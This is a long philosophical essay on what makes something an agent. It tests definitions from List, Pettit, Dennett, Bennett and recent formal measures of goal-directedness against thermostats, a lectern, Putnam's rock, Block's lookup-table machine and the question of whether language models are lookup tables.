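Suppose an engineer replaces the metal strip with three sensors of different kinds and a small computer that uses the middle reading. The room is at 19.2°C. Two sensors read 19.1°C and 19.3°C, and the third reads 26°C because someone has put a lamp beside it. The middle reading is 19.3°C, so the heating comes on. It would have come on whichever sensor had failed, because the other two would have given nearly the same result. Saying that the device registered the room as cold now gives us this information, which we wouldn't get by tracing the current from the two good sensors. The engineer also stores the target temperature in two places, so that either copy can replace the other.

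The computer can predict as well. It has learned from past readings that the house loses 0.6°C an hour and that the radiators take half an hour to warm up. At 19.8°C, it compares two options. Turning on the heating now would let the room fall to 19.5°C before it starts to warm, while waiting until 19.5°C would let it fall to 19.2°C, so the computer turns on the heating now.

This device seems to satisfy variable realization for both its goal and its representations. Pettit could object that all three sensors feed one computer, which operates one switch, so a single mechanism still produces the behavior. But a person's decisions to raise an arm also reach the muscles through the same nerves, whatever brain activity produced them, so disqualifying the thermostat for a shared last step would disqualify people too.

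So the line between agents and non-agents falls between a thermostat with spare sensors and one without, a difference that seems irrelevant to agency. Engineers add spare sensors so that a device will keep working when one fails, and it would be strange if this also turned the device into an agent. Similarly, if biologists discovered that a cat's brain could store each of its beliefs in only one way, with no spare capacity, this would show that cats are fragile, but hardly anyone would conclude that they are not agents.

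Variable realization also doesn't show that we need to describe the new device in terms of goals and representations. We could say that it is built to heat the room whenever two of its sensors show that the room is too cold. This design-stance description also covers every way one sensor might fail. A higher-level state, such as the water's boiling, can program for an effect without being a belief.

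Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher sympathetic to Dennett, offers a better reason to exclude simple thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposes a "unity condition", which says that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One sentence about a stimulus and a movement covers everything it does, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. Other animals look for food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. All that unites these episodes is that the animal does something likely to get it food.

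Bennett's condition also gives us a way to count the situations a thermostat can cope with. The frost, the open window and the party don't count as different situations for the simple thermostat, because it responds to the same stimulus with the same movement of a switch in all of them. Spare sensors add nothing, since they all measure the same thing. Prediction adds a little, because the heating can now come on at 19.8°C when the room is cooling and stay off at the same temperature when it is warming. But a short formula for the temperature and how fast it is changing would still cover every case. The tabletop robot does better by this count, and Dennett's fuel-buying device does better still. The robot approaches, grips and lifts a bottle differently depending on where and how it has fallen, and the simplest description of all these movements is that they are ways of getting an object upright.

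Bennett accepts that this makes the justification for talking of beliefs a matter of degree, but says some things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". His condition is close to Pettit's demand for situational robustness and could replace the vague requirement that the range of situations be reasonably wide. It can exclude the thermostat on the wall without excluding the robot, as Pettit wants. But the condition then excludes the thermostat because the thermostat's behaviour has too little variety, and the number of mechanisms inside it no longer matters.

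### Recent definitions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the thermostat to test or illustrate a definition of agency. Most of these definitions exclude it, but for different reasons.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, begin from a well-known classification by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a thermostat is a "simple reflex agent" because it applies a fixed rule to what it currently senses. They don't claim that this usage is wrong, but they set it aside because they are interested in the kind of agency people exercise when they deliberate. An agent in their sense builds a model of the world, uses it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably chooses the best. In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus weighs the exercise against an 80% chance of rain, and compares the result with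 taking the bus. The simple thermostat makes no such comparison, but the predictive one uses a crude model of the house to compare heating now with heating later, so it comes much closer to meeting their conditions than they may have intended.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines "functional agency" by three conditions. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper treats functional agency as a matter of degree, but it excludes the thermostat, which meets the first condition in its simplest form and the other two not at all. If someone replaced the boiler with a cooling unit, a simple thermostat would turn the unit on when the room was cold and keep it on as the room got colder. A thermostat that kept checking its predictions against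 the results could detect the change and turn the unit off. The distinction is useful, but the three conditions demand much more than List and Pettit do. The robot would also fail if it couldn't correct for having its wheels reversed.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a classification of systems based on memory and change. Class I systems have no memory, and we can work out their input from their output, apart from noise. Class II systems may have a memory and can transform their input more thoroughly, but only by fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them need be. They put thermostats in Class I, even those that adjust their own thresholds.

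This classification doesn't fit their definitions. If we know only that the heating is on, we can't tell whether the room is at 12°C or 19°C. The magnet also gives the old-fashioned thermostat a simple memory, since what it does at 20°C depends on what happened before. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is the engineers' term for on/off control. The mistake doesn't matter for the simple thermostat, which they wouldn't count as an agent in either class. The predictive thermostat is more of a problem because, if it keeps revising its estimate of how fast the house loses heat, its rules change as a result of its own activity, and it seems to belong in Class III. Kagan and colleagues could still deny that it is an agent, but they would need a further condition to explain why.

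Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, demands more than any of these. He lists five elements that every agent must have at least in part: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in the present situation. He grants that feedback explains how a system keeps to a target, but not how one target among several comes to matter. A thermostat with a single target has nothing to weigh it against, so it presumably falls below his minimum, however many sensors it has and however well it predicts. The tabletop robot, whose only goal is to keep things upright, would fall below it too. Pettit thinks one goal is enough for agency, so he can't exclude the thermostat this way without also excluding the robot.

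## The lectern and the rock: do the criteria exclude anything?

A thermostat at least responds to the temperature. A more sweeping objection is that, with enough ingenuity, we can describe anything as an agent, even an object that does nothing. Dennett raised this objection to his own view in *True Believers*, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If correct predictions are enough for agency, the lectern is an agent and so is everything else, in which case we learn nothing about a company by calling it one.

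On List's realist reading, the three conditions seem to exclude the lectern easily. If someone pushes the lectern into the corridor, nothing in it registers the move, and it does nothing to return. But this assumes that there is a fact about which goals and states an object has. Some technical arguments seem to show that we can find any goal, or any pattern of inner states, in any object.

### A goal for every behaviour

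Economists and computer scientists often represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Anything counts as a perfect maximiser if we give utility 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to every alternative. A rock that rolls downhill scores 1, and it would have scored 0 by staying at the top. An even simpler method is to give every outcome 0. All options are then equally good, so the rock maximises utility whatever it does. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this second method to early work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng on inferring goals from behaviour. They add that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

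These utility functions predict nothing, because we either write them after seeing the behaviour or make them loose enough to fit any behaviour. Dennett makes the same complaint about the lectern. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. A realist can also object that nothing in the rock corresponds to its goal. A thermostat has a dial that sets its goal, but the rock's utility function exists only in our description.

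### Putnam's rock

An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam threatens this reply, because it seems to show that the rock has whatever inner states we choose. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton, such as Block's Coke machine, is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B.

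Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because the radiation reaching it keeps changing. We can therefore label its conditions in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as s1 to s7. If "a" means being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" means being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just like an automaton that goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. By grouping the minutes differently, we can match the rock to any other automaton without inputs. If having a mind is just a matter of running the right automaton, the rock seems to have a mind.

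Chalmers replies that an implementation must support counterfactuals. The rule that A leads to B covers what the machine would do whenever it was in A, not only what it did between 12:00 and 12:07. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, the rock might have gone from a into a condition not on our list. An automaton may also have states it doesn't visit on a particular run. If its rules include a move from C to D, the rock must be such that it would go from its version of C to its version of D. Putnam matched the rock to only one run of the machine, which is not enough for the rock to implement the machine.

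Chalmers goes on to show that this reply doesn't fully work. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. With the dial in position 1, we match the clock's successive states to one run of the automaton. If that run never visits state C, we let the clock's starting state with the dial in position 2 count as C, and match the states after it to whatever follows C. We can satisfy every counterfactual by repeating this for any states still missing. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, and Chalmers thinks most physical objects probably contain both.

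Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. If an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on what happens to it as well as on its present state, whereas a clock goes through the same series of states regardless. But an object that behaves correctly could still count as implementing the automaton if it had a dial and kept a record of all its inputs. With these additions, a machine that always prints zero would also implement one that works out whether a number is prime and then prints zero whatever the answer. Chalmers rules this out by requiring states with several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the way the automaton specifies.

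The three conditions for agency already require something similar. An agent responds to its environment, and its beliefs and desires can vary separately. If List learned that the tea was in his office, he would go there instead of the kitchen, and if he stopped wanting tea, he would go to neither. To be an agent, the rock would need one state we could alter to change where it searched and another we could alter to change what it searched for. Grouping the minutes differently can't supply these states, because the rock doesn't search for anything.

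Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He argues that for a limited time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the series of states the automaton goes through when running a program. Chalmers had more or less granted this, so the dispute is over whether a trace is enough. It may be enough for consciousness. Chalmers acknowledges a worry, due to Tim Maudlin, that disconnecting an idle part of a system would remove some counterfactuals but could hardly change what the system is experiencing. The worry has little force for agency, because whether Pettit's kitchen robot was pursuing a goal when it binned the milk carton depends on what it would have done with a spoon. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who have answered arguments like Putnam's, generally by adding constraints on what counts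 as an implementation. A theorist of agency doesn't have to add a constraint on counterfactuals, because situational robustness already includes one.

### Whether the prediction depends on the predictor

An interpretationist has to exclude the lectern without appealing to its inner states. Dennett argues that we gain no predictive power by treating it as an agent, whereas treating people and chess computers as agents is often the only practical way to predict their behavior. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so we can rule out most moves just by assuming that the player wants to win.

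This makes agency seem to depend on who is predicting. An electrician explained to Dennett how he protected a water pump from lightning. Lightning always wants the best way to the ground, he said, but it sometimes gets "tricked" into taking a worse one, so he made a better path more obvious. The electrician found it useful to think of lightning this way, but a physicist could do without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the point by imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from the movements of subatomic particles. They would no more need to treat us as believers than a clever engineer needs to treat a thermostat as one. If being a believer depends on how useful it is to be treated as one, then we seem to be believers for one another but not for the Martians.

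Dennett denies this. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements and sounds, and the market would have responded in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett says that we are free to decide whether to treat something as an agent, but that the facts about how well this works are "perfectly objective".

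This is a good answer, but it changes the test. Dennett excluded the lectern because treating it as an agent told us nothing we didn't already know, and by that standard the Martians could exclude us. But the stockbroker counts as a believer because talk of beliefs and desires captures a pattern that a description of particles leaves out. Dennett should apply this second test to the lectern too. The lectern would still fail, because "it stays where it is" covers everything it does, and adding a desire doesn't unite any episodes that this description leaves separate. The second test is Bennett's unity condition again, and it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows.

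### List's argument from indispensability

List uses a related test to argue that some groups really are agents:

1. To make sense of how certain organised collectives behave, we have to ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
3. Therefore we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

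List describes the first premise as partly empirical and partly about the methods of social science. It covers firms and states, but not the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, because treating them as a single agent would explain nothing. He bases the second premise on the general principle that we should consult our best scientific theories of a domain to find out what exists in it. Physicists can't explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, so we are justified in thinking that these are real. The justification is provisional because a better theory might do without them.

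The Martians are a problem for the first premise. If "indispensable" means that no possible account could do without the property, a sufficiently detailed physics might do without the goals of firms, and without ours. If it means that we can't do without the property, the test depends on us, and List himself writes of explaining a group's behaviour from the standpoint of a social scientist. List could borrow Dennett's reply. List's premises concern explanation, and someone who predicts every movement in a boardroom hasn't necessarily explained why the firm would have cut production whichever manager had reported the fall in sales.

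List can also tolerate more dependence on the observer than Dennett can, because List treats the test only as evidence of agency. The moons of Jupiter don't depend on telescopes, even though astronomers needed telescopes to discover them. But the test can't show that something is not an agent. The second premise lets us infer that something is real if our explanations need it, but List offers no premise that lets us infer that something isn't real if they don't. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, so List's argument gives us no reason to call it an agent. List's definition still seems to count it as one, and this is the strongest objection to his view.

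### Comparing an agent with a device

Several groups of computer scientists have tried to replace these judgements with calculations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that we can describe any system either as a device, which responds to inputs according to a rule, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. They calculate the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent description (A) and under the device description (D). If we consider the two descriptions equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

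They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle chose each move according to its last move and whatever was in front of it. In the agent description, it was heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than a hundred million times as probable. The device description was also more probable when the triangle followed the walls, although an observer might have thought the triangle wanted to avoid them.

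Orseau and colleagues discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is clearly easier to describe as an agent, even when it works without looking ahead. We can state its goal in a few words, while a mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers.

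However, the verdict on the circling triangle depends heavily on which goals are available. The experimenters allowed only four, one for each balloon. Suppose we add a fifth, which rewards exactly the next step round the circle, and give all five equal weight. On their formula, the agent description then becomes roughly half a million times as probable as the device description. The fifth goal is the trivial utility function again. To exclude it, we have to make complicated goals less probable from the start, and Orseau and colleagues propose measuring a goal's complexity by the length of the shortest program that specifies it. They warn that if we also penalise descriptions for the computing time they need, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. They accept that the result is a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background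 knowledge and biases.

### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. It might wrongly count a rock as an agent because the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so is perfectly suited to stopping the water. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to them, whereas the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider.

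To test this, we have to intervene. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. We lower this to 10% and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If it starts going left, the cheese was a reason for its choice. A lectern fails any test of this kind because it stays where it is regardless of what results from staying.

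This test sets a much higher minimum than the three conditions do. A thermostat fails it, and also fails the definition of functional agency that Miehling and colleagues later based on it. A program that has stopped learning generally fails too, probably including AlphaGo's move-proposing network, which Orseau and colleagues considered a clear case for the agent description. An animal whose behaviour is entirely inherited would fail for the same reason.

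Kenton and colleagues soften this by allowing us to include the process that created the system. The thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known that it would control a cooling unit, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is true of the lectern and its carpenter, who would have built it taller for a taller speaker. The carpenter is an agent, so this result isn't absurd. But the lectern itself contributes nothing to the adaptation, which shows that the verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

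### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the earlier test's yes-or-no answer with a score. They also point out that the earlier test is arbitrary in requiring us to label some variables as "mechanisms". Whether it finds an agent in essentially the same example can depend on whether we apply that label.

Their score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since the system may pursue the goal imperfectly, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve each level of success, and use the level that best fits what the system does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that behaviour gives to the system's actual choices, minus the logarithm of the probability they would have by chance.

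Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an average of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how unlikely the result is to be an accident, not on whether it is good or bad.

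MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any such measure has to deal with the trivial utility function. If we allow goals that concern the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. They avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as where the cheese ends up. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a rock scores zero for the goal of being a rock. Broadly, the easier a goal is to achieve, the less we learn from seeing a system achieve it. In a larger experiment, an agent's score for reaching a goal area fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when they widened the area from one square to three, though it rose slightly, to 18.9, with four.

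The lectern is a harder case. Suppose that the centre of the civilised world is equally likely to be in this room or the next, and that we describe the lectern as having a choice between staying and moving next door. It stays either way, so it scores zero for the goal of being at the centre, like a mouse that always goes left. But for the goal of being in this room, it gets the full 0.69. To avoid this, we have to deny that it could have moved. With only one possible action, its maximum score is ln 1, which is zero. That is obviously the right description, but we know this from what a lectern is made of and how it works, not from the formula.

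The measure is therefore only as good as our choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that examining a system's internal workings might identify its goals more reliably, though this is still hard for neural networks. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead generates sets of behaviours, some more goal-directed than others, and compares how likely the observed behaviour is in each. This too requires us to decide beforehand what makes behaviour goal-directed.

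The behaviour of capable systems may reveal more about their internal workings. Adlam and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any system that can carry out long-term tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. Success at such tasks is therefore good evidence that a system meets the first of List's conditions. The lectern needs no model of anything to stay put, so its staying put is not good evidence that it meets this condition.

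### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that we can measure agency only relative to a "reference frame". They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. In their view, each of these conditions depends on a prior choice. When a person uses a stick, we can draw the person's boundary to include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we consider. To distinguish a meaningful goal from a trivial one, we need a principle such as preferring simple goals. And if a program always gives the same answer to the same input, we can say that it adapts, because its answers vary with its inputs, or that it doesn't, because its rule never changes.

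Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but that doesn't mean we can give him any speed we like. They also suggest that we might choose between frames by how well each helps us predict or explain, which would make some frames better than others. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

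The argument helps explain why the thermostat is hard to classify. On one reasonable view of what counts as adapting, it adapts whenever it turns on the heating, and on another it never adapts. The lectern's behaviour doesn't vary with its circumstances, so it doesn't adapt even on a generous view.

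## A lookup table and a remote-controlled puppet

The lectern does nothing that an agent would do, but two well-known thought experiments describe systems that do everything an agent would do and yet seem to have the wrong internal workings for agency. In one, a machine looks up every response in a stored table. In the other, something far away steers a body that moves about like a person.

### Block's machine

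Claude Shannon and John McCarthy suggested in 1956 that a huge table of conversations could fool a judge into taking a machine for a person. Block worked the idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

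When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A version that needs less storage keeps one reply to each possible opening remark, one to each possible response to that, and so on, in a branching tree.

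The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list.

The example also works with input other than typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of grids of black and white dots. We wouldn't call the Martians unintelligent because of this, yet only a finite number of such series can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson describe a table for the whole life of a man called Jones. It covers every pattern of light, pressure and so on that could reach the surface of his body over 150 years, and gives what Jones would do in each case. A chip containing the table controls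 a double of Jones, which philosophers call Blockhead. If Jones would go to the kitchen for tea, so would Blockhead, and if Jones had heard that the tea was in the office, both would go there.

### The size of the table

Suppose we ran the tabletop robot this way. Its scanner can distinguish 100 arrangements of objects, and it makes one movement a second for a minute. If the right movement depended only on the latest scan, 100 entries would be enough. But a robot that remembers where a bottle rolled out of sight needs a separate entry for each series of scans. There are 100 possible series after one step, 100 × 100 = 10,000 after two, and 100^60 = 10^120 after sixty. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store 10^40 entries.

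Conversation would need a much larger table. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations. The branching version needs only one reply to each of the judge's remarks, but if fifty of the sentences are the judge's, it still needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 entries.

The example counts against the behavioural reading of "having a state" even though nobody could build the machine. That reading is a claim about what having a goal is, and a coherent counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Block adds that the obstacle is a physical limit on how much information fits into a given space. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, and human psychology could still be exactly as it is now.

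A better worry is that our intuitions about such a remote case may be unreliable. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that we make the same judgement in familiar cases. Someone who can find a square root only by looking it up doesn't fully understand what a square root is, and someone who plays chess by asking an expert about every move doesn't understand the game. These cases better support the intuition that Blockhead isn't intelligent than the intuition that it isn't an agent, because the person who looks up the square root is plainly an agent with a goal. We therefore need a reason other than Blockhead's apparent lack of intelligence to deny that it is an agent.

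The size of the table does matter when we infer from a machine's behaviour how it works. If a real machine copes with an hour of unpredictable conversation, it can't be using a complete table, because no such table would fit in the universe. List thinks that if we can successfully interpret something as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one, and Blockhead gives him no reason to trust this evidence less in practice.

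### Why behaviour isn't enough

Blockhead has all of Jones's dispositions, including those for situations that never arise. It therefore has as much situational robustness as Jones, and on the behavioural reading it has the same goals.

Earlier objections to behaviourism were more limited than Block's. The ice-cream example counts only against defining desires one at a time. Another objection is that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain, but as Block points out, it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could act intelligently in every possible situation. His machine is an example of how a system could do this.

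The example also threatens interpretationism, since ascribing beliefs and desires to Blockhead predicts its behaviour exactly as well as ascribing them to Jones does. In 1978 Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by adding a condition. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had argued that the task of intelligence is to stop the amount of searching from growing exponentially as a problem gets longer. On Dennett's amended view, sensible responses show intelligence only if the system produces them without such exponential growth. Block answers that this gives up the purely behavioural view, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. He is right, even though the condition is modest and does not concern neurons.

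Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, defends behaviourism more directly. He argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. A defender of this view must explain what is wrong with the behaviour when every reply is sensible. One possible answer is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, whereas a person could go on. But nobody could pass a five-hundred-year test either, and the programmers could in principle make the table long enough to outlast any human life. The difference between Blockhead and Jones then has to be in how they produce their behaviour.

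### Organised from within

The second thought experiment comes from Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983). A body looks human and behaves as a human would, but a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical person would do after any given history of stimulation.

Pettit answers both cases by requiring that an agent's behaviour come from its own internal organisation, not from someone who controls it remotely or has rigged its responses in advance. One of Block's examples makes this requirement attractive. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so they are really playing each other, and Jones's brilliant chess is no evidence of his own ability.

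Pettit's requirement combines two ideas, that an agent isn't controlled from outside and that nobody rigged it, and only the second can exclude Blockhead. The computer on Mars is outside the body it controls, but Blockhead's table is on a chip inside its head, and nobody is sending it signals. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when there is an intelligent person at the other end. But that person has to hear the questions, whereas Blockhead's programmers finish their work before the judge types anything.

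Taken literally, this makes agency depend on history in an odd way. Suppose a cosmic accident produced a machine identical to Block's, with the same table but no programmers. Nobody would have rigged it, but Block says it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only be searching a list. A designer's foresight also can't be enough to disqualify a system. The builder of the tabletop robot foresaw that bottles would fall over, and Pettit still counts it as an agent. Block similarly allows that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however hard the parents worked to develop it.

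Dretske thinks that history matters to agency, but Pettit can't adopt his view without denying that ants and bees are agents. Pettit would do better to explain what is wrong with the lookup table as it is now.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson offer an explanation of this kind. What a thinker believes on Tuesday depends on what they believed on Monday and what has happened since. In Blockhead, the entries for Tuesday's behaviour already exist on Monday. Monday's events determine which entries the chip will use, but not what they contain. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe sends the cook to the sauce recipe, but it didn't produce the sauce recipe's contents.

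This isn't quite enough, because the rules of an ordinary computer program also exist before it runs. A Coke machine's two states and their effects are fixed from the start, and a coin only changes which state it is in. The important difference is that most programs reuse their states, while Blockhead never uses an entry twice, since each entry belongs to one complete history. Jones's single belief that there is tea in the kitchen can lead him to go there, tell a guest where to look, and avoid buying more. Blockhead does all these things too, but from separate entries that have nothing in common except that they match what Jones would do.

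A defender of the three conditions can therefore name the one that Blockhead fails. Blockhead arguably has a representational state, because its place in the table carries information about everything that has happened to it. But it has no state that specifies how things should be. We could make Jones prefer coffee by changing one desire, whereas to make Blockhead behave as if it preferred coffee, we would have to rewrite an enormous number of entries one at a time. Chalmers's requirement that a state have several parts, each with its own effects, would exclude Blockhead for much the same reason.

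Pettit would then have to care more about inner organisation than he seems to want to. He doesn't require the tabletop robot's goal to be a distinct part, and someone could build a version that needs no memory and works from a table of only 100 entries. It would be less extreme than Blockhead because it would use the same entry whenever the same arrangement recurred, but its tendency to set things upright would exist only in the pattern of the entries. Pettit could exclude this robot and accept only those with a more general way of working out their movements. Or he could accept it and say that a goal may consist in a pattern of responses if the system reuses them across enough situations. The second option better fits his view of agency as a thin category, but it makes the boundary vague again.

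### Where the agent is in the puppet case

The word "outside" also causes trouble, because it can't mean outside the skin. If surgeons moved Jones's brain to another city and connected it to his body by radio, his body would still move because of what he believed and wanted. In a more elaborate example from Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, a man called Tex sits in a laboratory in Dallas with an enormous book of instructions, which together amount to a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. A robot sends him coded signals by radio, and he looks up what to do and sends back signals that move the robot. When the robot enters Kowloon, Tex may not know that Kowloon exists. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that someone believes she is entering Kowloon. They call her Lin, and she consists of the robot, the radio, the book and parts of Tex's brain.

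The example can help locate the agent even if we doubt that Lin understands anything. As long as Tex follows the book, the robot turns left only if the instructions lead to that result, whether or not he wants it to. So if there is an agent whose goals explain the robot's route, it is the larger system, and Tex is one of its parts. An ordinary puppeteer, by contrast, is the agent, because the puppet turns left when she wants it to, and so her goals explain its movements.

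Peacocke's body differs from both cases because its controller is a stored list. If the argument about Blockhead is correct, putting the list on Mars doesn't create an agent, and neither does counting the body and the computer as one system. The only agent in this case would be whoever compiled the list, and that person isn't steering the body now. If the computer instead had reusable states that tracked the body's surroundings and set goals for it, the body and computer together would meet the three conditions.

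The body is not an agent on its own in any of these cases, because it would collapse if the signals stopped. The puppet is therefore a good objection to judging a body by its movements, but a weak one to the three conditions. They require a system's own states to guide its actions, and the states that guide the puppet belong to something else or to a larger whole.

### Whether a language model is a lookup table

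People sometimes dismiss large language models as enormous lookup tables. These models receive text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

Even if each parameter, a number that training adjusts, could hold a complete table entry, a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters would have room for all 2.5 billion texts of two tokens but less than 1% of the 125 trillion texts of three tokens. Most long strings of tokens are gibberish, but leaving them out would still leave far too many texts. If only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be 2^1000, or about 10^301, texts of 1,000 tokens.

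So the model can't store a separate answer for every text. It has to use the same parameters for vast numbers of texts, most of which nobody has ever written. Someone could in principle describe the model with a table listing each text and the probabilities the model would give, but someone could also describe Jones this way over a limited lifetime, and that doesn't make him Blockhead. Whether a system is like Blockhead depends on how it produces its responses. The model's parameters stay fixed while it reads, but it calculates new internal values from the text, and the early values help determine the later ones. Nobody wrote those later values down beforehand, so Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's complaint about Blockhead doesn't apply.

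However, being much smaller than a lookup table doesn't show that a system has beliefs and goals, because crude rules can also save it from storing every answer. Block describes a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It searches for key words, so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it responds with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It can respond to any sentence and is much smaller than most language models, so on size alone it is even further from being a table than they are. Yet Block regards it as "totally without intelligence".

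A model might also combine the two methods. Block suggests that a machine could do as well as most people in a conversation with a fairly small collection of stored replies and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. He points out that human judges are easy to fool, and that an ordinary person in a long test would get bored and lose track. This is a more realistic suspicion about language models than the complete table, since a model can memorise some passages from its training text and handle others by shallow patterns. We can't tell from a model's parameter count how much of its performance comes from memorised text and shallow patterns. Testing it on unfamiliar problems is more informative, because a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem can't be a stored reply.

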